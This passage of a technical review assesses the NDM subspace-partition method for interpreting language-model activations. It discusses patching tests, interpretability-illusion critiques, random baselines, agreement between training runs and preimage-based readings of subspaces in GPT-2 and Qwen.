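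NDM beats the clusters in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but its average advantage is large only when the scores are normalized per dimension. The plain scores average 0.69 for NDM and 0.68 for the clusters, while the scores per dimension average 0.71 and 0.42. So the clusters also concentrate each variable's effect, but apparently in larger subspaces that contain a lot of other information.

According to Huang and Hahn's appendix, the cluster-based partition took its block sizes from the clusters themselves, although the caption of their main results table implies that every baseline used NDM's. The partition had only 7 to 9 subspaces per layer, compared with 11 to 13 for NDM. Having fewer subspaces lowers the maximum score, but only by about 0.04 on average, which is much less than the gap of 0.15.

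The coefficient can also fail to show that a subspace mixes two variables, because it scores each test separately. For example, if a single medium-sized subspace in layer 8 contained both the position and the name of the subject, it could do well in both tests 3 and 4.

### How the settings were chosen

Unlike R, the settings depended on the output, because Huang and Hahn chose them using these same five tests. The 24 combinations they tried had average scores between 0.52 and 0.71, with a median of 0.63, and they reported the highest. So 0.71 probably overestimates how well NDM would do on a new variable or model, where nobody could use known circuits to choose the settings.

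Huang and Hahn also chose the best result for the clusters, so that choice doesn't explain NDM's lead over them. They tried several ways of clustering the features and building subspaces from the clusters, 13 of which produced usable partitions. The average scores of these partitions ranged from 0.31 to 0.56, with a median of 0.47. NDM's lead is about as large between the medians as between the best results, and 22 of the 24 NDM settings beat the best cluster-based partition.

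The average score over all settings also rises with more computation, which choosing the best setting couldn't explain. It goes from 0.60 with the smallest search to 0.63 and 0.66 with the larger ones, and from 0.61 to 0.65 with the longer merging interval, which usually means more training. If the extra computation brings NDM closer to the minimum of its objective, this suggests that the objective itself favours partitions that match the circuits.

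The choice of text matters about as much as the settings. Huang and Hahn collected GPT-2's activations on the MiniPile text dataset. When they used OpenWebText instead, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 with the chosen settings and from 0.71 to 0.60 with the next-best ones. This is surprising because OpenWebText resembles GPT-2's training data. Huang and Hahn suspect MiniPile helps because it is more diverse.

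Changing the distribution of text can change which parts of an activation depend on each other. For example, the topic and the current token would be more closely linked in a collection of legal documents and cookery blogs than in one of general news. But if GPT-2 has one correct partition, a good method should find nearly the same one from either collection. Test 1 comes close to showing this, since its scores didn't get worse when the text changed. The scores on the other four tests did, so the subspaces for those variables are less certain.

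Five tests are also a small sample. Four use the same circuit, two of those use the same layer, and all the prompts follow fixed templates. Choosing the settings on the name task and reporting only the score on the year task, or the reverse, would give a fairer estimate. Another option would be to choose the settings by a measure that needs no circuits, such as the mutual information between subspaces, though merging blocks changes that measure too.

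### Conflicts between memory and context

No available circuits for larger models were detailed enough to repeat these tests. Huang and Hahn instead wrote prompts for which two mechanisms would produce different answers. One prompt includes the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model later has to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can answer "Physics" from memory or "Literature" from the context.

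They used two corrupted versions of each prompt:

- To disrupt memory, they replaced the laureate's name with an invented one in both places. The model knows nothing about the invented person, but it can still copy the answer from the context.
- To disrupt copying, they replaced only the first name. The name in the last sentence then has no earlier match, but the model can still recall the person's real field.

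The invented names had the same number of tokens as the real ones, so the positions lined up. Huang and Hahn patched one subspace at a time, at every token position. They kept only laureates whose field the model could correctly give in a single token, which left 552 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 719 for Gemma-2-2B.

Without patching, Qwen answered from the context about 60% of the time. Patching in the whole activation from the prompt that disrupts memory made it always answer from the context, and patching in the whole activation from the prompt that disrupts copying made it always answer from memory.

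One of Qwen's subspaces, with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions, had the full effect on its own when the patch disrupted memory and no effect when the patch disrupted copying. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma also had subspaces with a strong effect under one corruption and a negligible effect under the other. In partitions from PCA, a random rotation or the original coordinates, subspaces that mattered for one mechanism tended to matter for the other too.

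These results provide some of the evidence that the Gini coefficient can't, because they show two mechanisms acting through different subspaces of the same layer. The size of the subspaces doesn't explain the results. If a subspace had a large effect only because it contained more of the activation, we would expect it to affect both mechanisms.

Huang and Hahn caution that patching shows only that the subspaces mediate the two mechanisms, not that they encode the two kinds of knowledge. A subspace could instead matter because it contains the person's name, which the model needs to look up the field, or because it records that the name has occurred before. The first possibility is quite plausible because the name in the last sentence changes when the corruption disrupts memory but stays the same when it disrupts copying. A subspace that contained only the current name might therefore look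 specific to memory if the model mainly used it in the last sentence. For Qwen, Huang and Hahn separately examined which inputs produce similar activations and concluded that the 256-dimensional subspace and one other do encode knowledge from memory.

A good partition need not separate the two mechanisms in every layer. In early layers, both mechanisms depend on the current token, and in late layers, the answer may already be determined. Huang and Hahn used preliminary patching experiments to choose one middle layer in each model. They also tried 8 combinations of settings for Qwen and 10 for Gemma and kept the best, but they don't specify how they ranked them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such subspaces exist, but weaker evidence that NDM would find them in a layer and model that nobody had examined before.

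### Dormant pathways

All these tests assume that if patching a subspace changes the output, the model normally uses that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this assumption can be false.

Their basic example has two dimensions. The first coordinate varies with the input, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second would change the output if it moved, but it is always zero on real inputs. Neither carries any information to the output. Suppose the clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0), and we patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 v, or (−1, −1), and the result is

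(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, a value it never has on real inputs. This opens a pathway that the model never uses and changes the output, so the diagonal direction falsely appears to carry the variable.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to search the layer 8 MLP, the part of the layer that contains its neurons, for a single direction that encodes the subject's position. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions have no effect on anything later.

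| Patch | Reduction in logit difference, MLP | Reduction in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the direction in the MLP had a substantial effect, but patching the whole MLP activation had none in the expected direction, and the effect of the direction mostly disappeared without the part that nothing reads. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. (A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. For the residual stream, "later components" means the three heads that copy the name.)

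The problem was slightly stronger when Makelov and colleagues patched 100-dimensional subspaces of the MLP instead of single directions. They also found directions with this problem after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so these directions don't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They recommend patching in the residual stream and checking the result with other evidence.

In reply, Huang and Hahn give three reasons why their tests should be reliable. NDM searches for independent subspaces rather than for large patching effects, they patch the residual stream, and they also examined what the subspaces encode.

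For the two-dimensional example, the first reason is correct. If we split the plane along its diagonals, the two coordinates are always equal, so each determines the other. The correct split, along the original axes, also gives a smaller sum of neighbor distances. If two neighbors are ε apart, their distance along each diagonal is ε/√2, and the two distances add up to 1.41ε. Along the original axes, the sum is only ε, because the second coordinate never changes. NDM would therefore choose the original axes, and patching either of them would have no effect.

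This argument works only to the extent that the subspaces are independent. If they are, any combination of their values can occur naturally, so a patch creates nothing unusual. But the subspaces NDM finds in GPT-2 depend on each other. With the chosen threshold, two blocks of 32 dimensions can share up to about 2.5 nats of information without merging. In test 4, several subspaces contain information about the subject's name, so patching one of them produces an activation that partly encodes John and partly encodes Mary, a mixture that may never occur on real text.

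The training also isn't completely independent of patching effects, since Huang and Hahn chose its settings by how concentrated those effects were. But choosing among 24 partitions optimizes for those effects far less than training R on them directly, as DAS does.

The problem is less likely in the residual stream, but still possible. Makelov and colleagues checked that the later components of GPT-2, taken together, read every direction of the residual stream after layer 8. But the three heads that copy the name in this task read only 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so a direction can be almost irrelevant to one task even if other parts of the model use it.

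Test 3 allows a direct check of this, because it concerns the same variable at the same point in the network as Makelov and colleagues' successful patch. Patching their single direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, from an average of about 3.5. Patching NDM's most important subspace, which has 32 dimensions, reduced it by 2.31, or about two thirds if the average was similar on Huang and Hahn's prompts. The subspace probably contains only part of the position information. Measuring how much of the direction lies inside the subspace would show whether the two methods agree, and would take only one matrix multiplication.

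*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) also disputes whether "illusion" is the right word. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in a small linear network, the distinction between a real pathway and a dormant one depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation can exchange their roles. They answer that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, giving a worse explanation. That answer doesn't help in choosing between two partitions of the same residual stream, because rotations there stay within one activation.

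### Random baselines

A high score on an intervention test means little if a method that has learned almost nothing can match it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values. In one version, the decoder directions never changed. In another, they could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In a third, the encoder weights stayed random, so the autoencoder couldn't learn which inputs each latent should respond to.

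On a benchmark that measures how precisely one can edit a single fact, these baselines scored 0.73 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72. The baselines also scored close to the trained autoencoders on automatic interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on finding single latents that detect a concept (0.69 versus 0.72).

NDM's tests are more convincing, because a random rotation scores 0.21 and even the worst NDM setting scores 0.52. One likely reason is that a partition has no spare directions to choose from, whereas an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B in this study had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so some of them will be useful by chance.

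A random rotation is an easy baseline to beat because it doesn't depend on the data. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests applying the method to a transformer with random weights, which is a harder baseline. Common scores for autoencoders often fail to distinguish such a model from a trained one, possibly because the random network preserves structure that is already in the text. The patching tests wouldn't work on a random GPT-2, which can't do the tasks, but we could still measure how much NDM lowers the mutual information between its subspaces. If the drop were as large as in the trained model, we could infer little from it about what GPT-2 has learned.

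### Agreement between training runs

If the activations determine the subspaces, training the same method twice should give the same result, but for individual sparse features it often doesn't. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that autoencoders can learn different features when only the random seed changes, and that smaller autoencoders learn more consistent features across seeds.

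Later results show the same pattern. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 91.8% of features had a match in a second run for autoencoders with 512 latents, compared with 87.0% for those with 4,096 and 54.5% for those with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for an autoencoder with 15 latents.

The subspaces may be more stable than the features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in either almost all of them or almost none, and the first group was larger.

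The unstable features had different directions in each run, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace. The main directions of this subspace in one run described the unstable features of another run well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data, where autoencoders recovered the subspace of a group of features but not the individual features. We would expect this if an autoencoder can divide a multidimensional feature in many equally good ways, and it is a reason to look for subspaces rather than single directions.

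However, this only weakly supports any particular partition. The subspace of the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the whole space. Two runs could agree on a subspace that large and still disagree completely about the smaller groups inside it.

For NDM, the equivalent test would be to train several partitions of the same layer and compare their blocks. If Rₛ is a block from one run and R′ₜ is a block from another, their overlap is

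‖Rₛ R′ₜᵀ‖² / dₛ

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The overlap is 1 if block s lies entirely inside block t. For two random blocks of 64 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, it would average 64/768, or 0.08.

Huang and Hahn trained one partition per layer for each combination of settings, so their scores don't show how much the result varies between runs. A proper test would vary both the order of the data and the random rotation used to initialize R. In their experiments R always starts as the identity matrix, and their results with splitting suggest that the starting point matters a lot. If runs from different rotations produced the same blocks, the blocks would be much more likely to come from the activations than from the model's original coordinates.

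Agreement between seeds wouldn't be enough on its own. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that this consistency is desirable, but that faithfulness to the model's mechanism is probably more important. PCA, for example, gives essentially the same directions every time, but its better version scored only 0.38 on the patching tests.

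## Reading what a subspace encodes

Patching can only test variables that a researcher has already thought of. If nobody has a guess about what a subspace encodes, we can look at inputs that produce similar activations in it and work out what they have in common.

### Preimages

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, developed this approach for whole activations. (Both Huang and Hahn were on the team.) If an activation records only that the subject of the sentence is John, it should stay the same when "John is on leave today" becomes "John has a cute dog". The set of inputs that lead to an activation, called its preimage, therefore reveals what the activation encodes. Different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation, so the definition allows a small distance ε:

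B = { x : D(f(x), h) ≤ ε }

Here h is the activation to interpret, f(x) is the activation that input x produces at the same place in the network, and D is a measure of distance.

There are too many possible inputs to list, so Huang and colleagues trained a second network to generate likely candidates from h, then ran each candidate through the original model to check its distance. In GPT-2's circuit for the task with Mary and John, their readings of 26 attention heads differed in only three cases from the earlier analysis, which had needed several methods tailored to the task.

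The choice of ε affects the reading. One example is an activation for 920 + 878 in a small network that adds three-digit numbers. With a small ε, the matching inputs all had 9 and 8 as their hundreds digits and 2 and 7 as their tens digits. With a larger ε, the tens digits could be any pair that adds up to 9. With an even larger ε, the inputs shared only the approximate sums of the hundreds and of the tens. The readings became coarser but didn't contradict each other.

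The few nearest matches can be misleading on their own. At the plus sign in 982 + 347, every possible input was in the preimage, because no two inputs' activations differed by more than 0.0184 and the threshold was 0.1. Yet the nearest matches all began with the digits 9 and 8, in either order, as if the activation stored those digits. Replacing the activation with its average hardly changed the output, which confirmed that the network wasn't using it.

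### Why subspaces are easier to read

Huang and Hahn applied the idea to the subspaces NDM found, but used a search instead of the second network. They ran GPT-2 Small on 2,000 texts from MiniPile and 2,000 prompts from the two circuit tasks, which gave 1,178,970 activations per layer. They rotated these with R and stored the part in each subspace separately. To read an activation in one subspace, they searched for stored activations whose cosine similarity to it was above a threshold, usually 0.85, and looked at the texts those came from. Two activations with a similarity above 0.85 point within 32 degrees of each other in that subspace.

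The same search in the whole space would usually find too few matches, because they would have to agree on everything the activation encodes. Suppose it encodes the current token "a", the previous token "under" and position 118. The circuit prompts are too short to reach position 118, so at most 2,000 stored activations come from that position. If one token in 50 is "a", about 40 of those remain. If "under" comes before one "a" in 500, we would expect only 0.08 matches. When each subspace is searched separately, the matches have to agree only on what that subspace encodes.

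Large subspaces can also hide small ones. If an activation is ten times as long in subspace A as in subspace B, its cosine similarity with another activation of the same proportions is

(100 cos_A + cos_B) / 101

Two such activations that agree perfectly in A and point in opposite directions in B still have a similarity of 0.98. Reading the two subspaces together would miss whatever B encodes, even though an attention head might read only from B.

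### One token in four subspaces

Huang and Hahn's main example is the token "a" in a passage about software licences, where the previous token is "under". They read its activation after layer 4 in four subspaces:

- In subspace 2, the matching inputs have the same current token, "a".
- In subspace 6, they have the same previous token, "under".
- In subspace 7, they come from about the same position in the text, near 118.
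- In subspace 8, they come from texts about licences and permission.

They then kept each subspace fixed and changed the input. Subspace 7 matched tokens near positions 384 and 565 with others at similar positions, and raising the threshold to 0.99 made the positions agree more closely. Subspace 8 grouped descriptions of medical or physical processes for one input and online advertisements for another. In each subspace, the value changed with the input but the kind of information stayed the same, as we would expect of a variable.

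For the word "license", subspace 2 had too few matches above 0.85, so Huang and Hahn lowered the threshold to 0.75. They think the subspace probably encodes a little more than the current token. In subspace 6, they had to lower it to 0.7 for a token that followed "copyrighted work". Some of the matches had "work" shortly before the token and others had "COPYRIGHT", so this subspace seems to hold two previous tokens in some cases.

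### The inventory of two layers

Huang and Hahn tried to read every subspace in layers 4 and 9.

| Reading | Layer 4: subspaces (total dimensions) | Layer 9: subspaces (total dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | 5 (512) | 5 (416) |
| Previous token | 1 (64) | none |
| Repetition | 1 (64) | none |
| Induction output | none | 1 (64) |
| Position | 1 (32) | 1 (32) |
| Topic | 1 (32) | 1 (64) |
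| Syntactic role | none | 1 (64) |
| No clear reading | 2 (64) | 4 (128) |

**Local context.** Five subspaces in layer 4, with two thirds of its dimensions, encode the last few tokens in slightly different ways. At the name "John", for example, subspace 0 encodes that the token is a first name and that there are other names nearby, while subspace 1 encodes exactly "John". These aren't independent, because "John" is a first name. The five subspaces therefore look more like parts of one variable, or of a few closely related ones, than like five separate variables. NDM could easily have failed to merge them, since its rule makes large blocks hard to merge, and subspaces 0 and 1 have 128 dimensions each.

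Subspace 0 can also encode a phrase that spans several tokens. At the tokens "for" and "a", it encodes the current token, but at the next token, "while", it encodes the whole phrase "for a while". Huang and Hahn describe its content as the current unit of meaning.

**Induction output.** Induction finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. The layer 9 subspace interpreted as induction output had by far the largest effect when researchers patched the starting year. In ordinary text, it encodes whatever the model has copied, such as "79", "10" or the word fragment "ant". Patching alone would have suggested too narrow a description, because the prompts varied only the year.

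**Repetition.** Subspace 4 in layer 4 has two readings. If the current token is fairly rare and has already occurred several times, as "water" had in one text, the matches are different tokens that have also been repeated. Otherwise, the matches share the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the subspace might hold the current token by default until a repetition signal overwrites it, or that the partition might be faulty and combine two variables.

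One could distinguish these two explanations by training a classifier to predict the current token from this subspace, using only repeated tokens. The classifier should do badly if the repetition signal overwrites the token, and well if the subspace holds both. It is quite plausible that the subspace holds both, because a repetition signal might need far fewer dimensions than NDM's minimum of 32.

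Subspace 9 of layer 4 has no clear reading. Nearly all its activations point in a similar direction, so nearly every input counts as a match and the preimage is useless. The activations differ mainly in length. They are usually short in the middle of a word that spans several tokens, and about 2,000 long at the end-of-text marker. The search uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so it can't detect the main way these activations vary. Euclidean distance, which NDM used in training, would be a natural alternative.

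The same pattern appears in the layer 8 subspace that had the largest effect in the patching test for the subject's position. A subspace can therefore have a large effect on the model even if its preimages are unreadable. Huang and Hahn suggest that this subspace might keep later attention heads from attending to part of the text. If so, the variable is defined by its effect on later layers, and the preimages might have nothing obvious in common.

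### Local and transported knowledge in Qwen

Huang and Hahn also read the two subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B where patching most disrupted the model's memory of Nobel laureates. They built a new store of activations from 2,000 MiniPile texts and 250 prompts that each contained true statements about two laureates.

Subspace 2 seems to hold knowledge about the name at the current position. When the model has read only part of a name, the matches are other first names or partial names. Once there are enough tokens to identify the person, the matches are people from the same field, such as economists. (This subspace also needed a threshold of 0.7.)

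Subspace 6 seems to hold knowledge that attention heads have copied from other positions. At "Kenneth", which isn't enough to identify anyone, it still encodes "Literature", the field of the previous laureate. It does the same at ordinary tokens such as "Prize" and at full stops. Huang and Hahn hypothesize that the model retrieves a fact into subspace 2 once it recognizes a name, and that attention heads then copy the fact to other positions, into a subspace like 6 in a later layer. They say confirming this would take more rigorous experiments.

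Subspace 6 might contain a copy of the word "Literature" from the previous sentence rather than knowledge from the model's memory. Because the statements were true, the field in memory was also the field written in the text. The patching results favour memory, since subspace 6 had the second-largest effect when the patch disrupted it. Adding false statements to the store would test this more directly. After a sentence that gives Max Planck the prize in Literature, the matches should involve physics if the subspace holds knowledge from memory, and literature if it holds a copy of the text.

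### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence from preimages is that their interpretations are consistent across inputs. Researchers have to interpret each SAE latent separately, but a few preimages from an NDM subspace are often enough to guess what the others will encode.

A random subspace of 96 dimensions might also match tokens with themselves, because the current token probably affects most directions in an early layer. Huang and Hahn read only the partition that did best on the patching tests, so they have no random rotation to compare it with. The readings of position and topic are more convincing, and so is the reading of subspace 6, which encodes the previous token and almost nothing about the current one.

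Another weakness is that finding a pattern is weaker evidence if researchers can keep adjusting the threshold until they see one. Huang and colleagues write that they adjusted the threshold, ε, until they could read coherent concepts from the preimage. A fixed threshold wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because chance similarities are larger in a subspace of 32 dimensions than in one of 128. The addition example suggests, though, that lowering the threshold mostly makes a reading coarser, which is harmless if one reports the coarser reading.

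The examples in the paper aren't all typical. For one subspace in layer 6, Huang and Hahn chose two inputs that triggered induction, because on many other inputs the subspace mostly encoded the current token. Many activations had too few matches in the store to interpret. When the relevant word was far back in the text, Huang and Hahn used gradients to highlight the tokens that mattered, but the highlights were usually too concentrated on the most recent token.

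An unreadable subspace is hard to count as evidence for or against a partition. It could result from a flaw in the method, such as too little training, or it could encode a real variable that has no human name. If we count every readable subspace as a success and every unreadable one as an unnamed variable, no set of readings could show that a partition is wrong.

### Scoring a reading

Huang and Hahn report no blind or automated scoring of their readings. In earlier work, Huang and colleagues asked the language model Claude 3 to interpret preimages from the addition network. Its interpretations reflected the main information in almost all cases, but that network's variables are digits and sums, which are much easier to name than the contents of GPT-2.

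Recent scoring methods mostly target single SAE latents. They should be fairly easy to adapt to subspaces, because Huang and Hahn argue that reading a preimage is roughly the same as inspecting one latent of an SAE trained inside the subspace with one latent active at a time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model writes an explanation of a latent and a scorer uses it to predict where the latent is active.

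The prediction step matters because, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, examples that activate a latent don't test whether an explanation is specific to them. An explanation such as "ordinary English prose" could fit every match and nearly every other input. Huang and colleagues also looked at inputs outside the preimage, which helps with this problem, but the search in subspaces returns only the matches.

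*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a blind test from the benchmark SAEBench. A judge writes a description of a latent from 15 passages, then predicts which of 14 new, unmarked passages activate it. Ten of the 14 are random, so a judge who always answered "none" could score 71%. A version for preimages should use equal numbers of matches and non-matches.

Other controls would also be useful:

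- **Arbitrary groups.** *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) asks language models to label clusters of solutions, and also gives them collections of solutions that don't share a cluster. If judges find convincing labels for those too, their labels for real clusters mean little.
- **Blank explanations.** *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trains a scoring model with the explanation left blank. If such a model does nearly as well, the score isn't measuring the quality of the explanation.
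- **Human agreement.** *ScopeSAE* (2026) checks GPT-4o's ratings of features against those of human annotators. This shows whether the model judges as people do, but people can also see patterns that aren't there.

One could test whether a subspace acts like a variable by giving a judge a single description of it, such as "position in the text", along with an input and two candidates. The judge would predict which candidate is closer to the input in that subspace. Guessing would be right half the time. Using inputs that nobody had looked at before would test whether the description holds generally.

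Several of the readings don't need a judge. A short program could count how often the matches in subspace 6 share a previous token, or measure how far apart the positions are in subspace 7, and compare the results with those for a random rotation. This would take little extra computing, since the stored activations already come with their texts.
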